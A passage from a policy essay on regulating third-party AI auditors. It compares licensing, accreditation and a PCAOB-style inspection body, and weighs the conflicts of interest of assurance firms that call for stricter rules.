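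A 2026 Virginia law requires a study of how to license auditors. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects lawmakers to consider a bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Koivula and Tlaie instead propose that recognised accreditation bodies certify assessors against a common standard, once one exists.

A licence shows only that an auditor met certain requirements on the day it was issued. One proposal is therefore to create a supervisor of AI auditors like the PCAOB, which the US Congress set up in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from the company. The PCAOB registers auditors, writes standards for their work and can fine or ban them. Its inspectors also review finished audits, and in about 46% of those they reviewed in 2023, they found that the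 auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB picks many audits because they are riskier, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, but the finding suggests how much poor work can go unnoticed without inspections.

California's agency will be able to investigate violations and remove auditors from the registry, and the public will be able to report misconduct. New York City's experience with hiring tools suggests that complaints are not enough, and outsiders who see only a redacted report would struggle to know when to complain. A supervisor could select some audits at random each year, obtain the full files and regrade the same logs.

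Without agreed criteria, inspectors would have the same difficulty as the auditors they supervise. They could establish that an auditor of Lark had missed six wrong marks, but not that the auditor had been wrong to call Lark safe. To assess the safety claim, they might end up checking whether the auditor had filled in the right forms, as Power would predict.

Some of the people calling for stricter rules would profit from them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticises the White House accord for not defining who may conduct assessments or what independence requires. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside review of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. She also praises a joint offering from the company AIUC and the AICPA, the US accountants' professional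 body. It combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with AIUC's quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

She may be right despite this interest, and the National Law Review found the same gaps in the accord. But while disclosing conflicts would burden Schellman as well as its rivals, requiring accreditation would favour firms that already have it. Small research groups such as METR and Apollo may know more about testing models than most accounting firms, yet they could have the most trouble paying for the paperwork. Whoever writes the rules should therefore ask auditors what good work involves, but should not let them decide who may compete with them.
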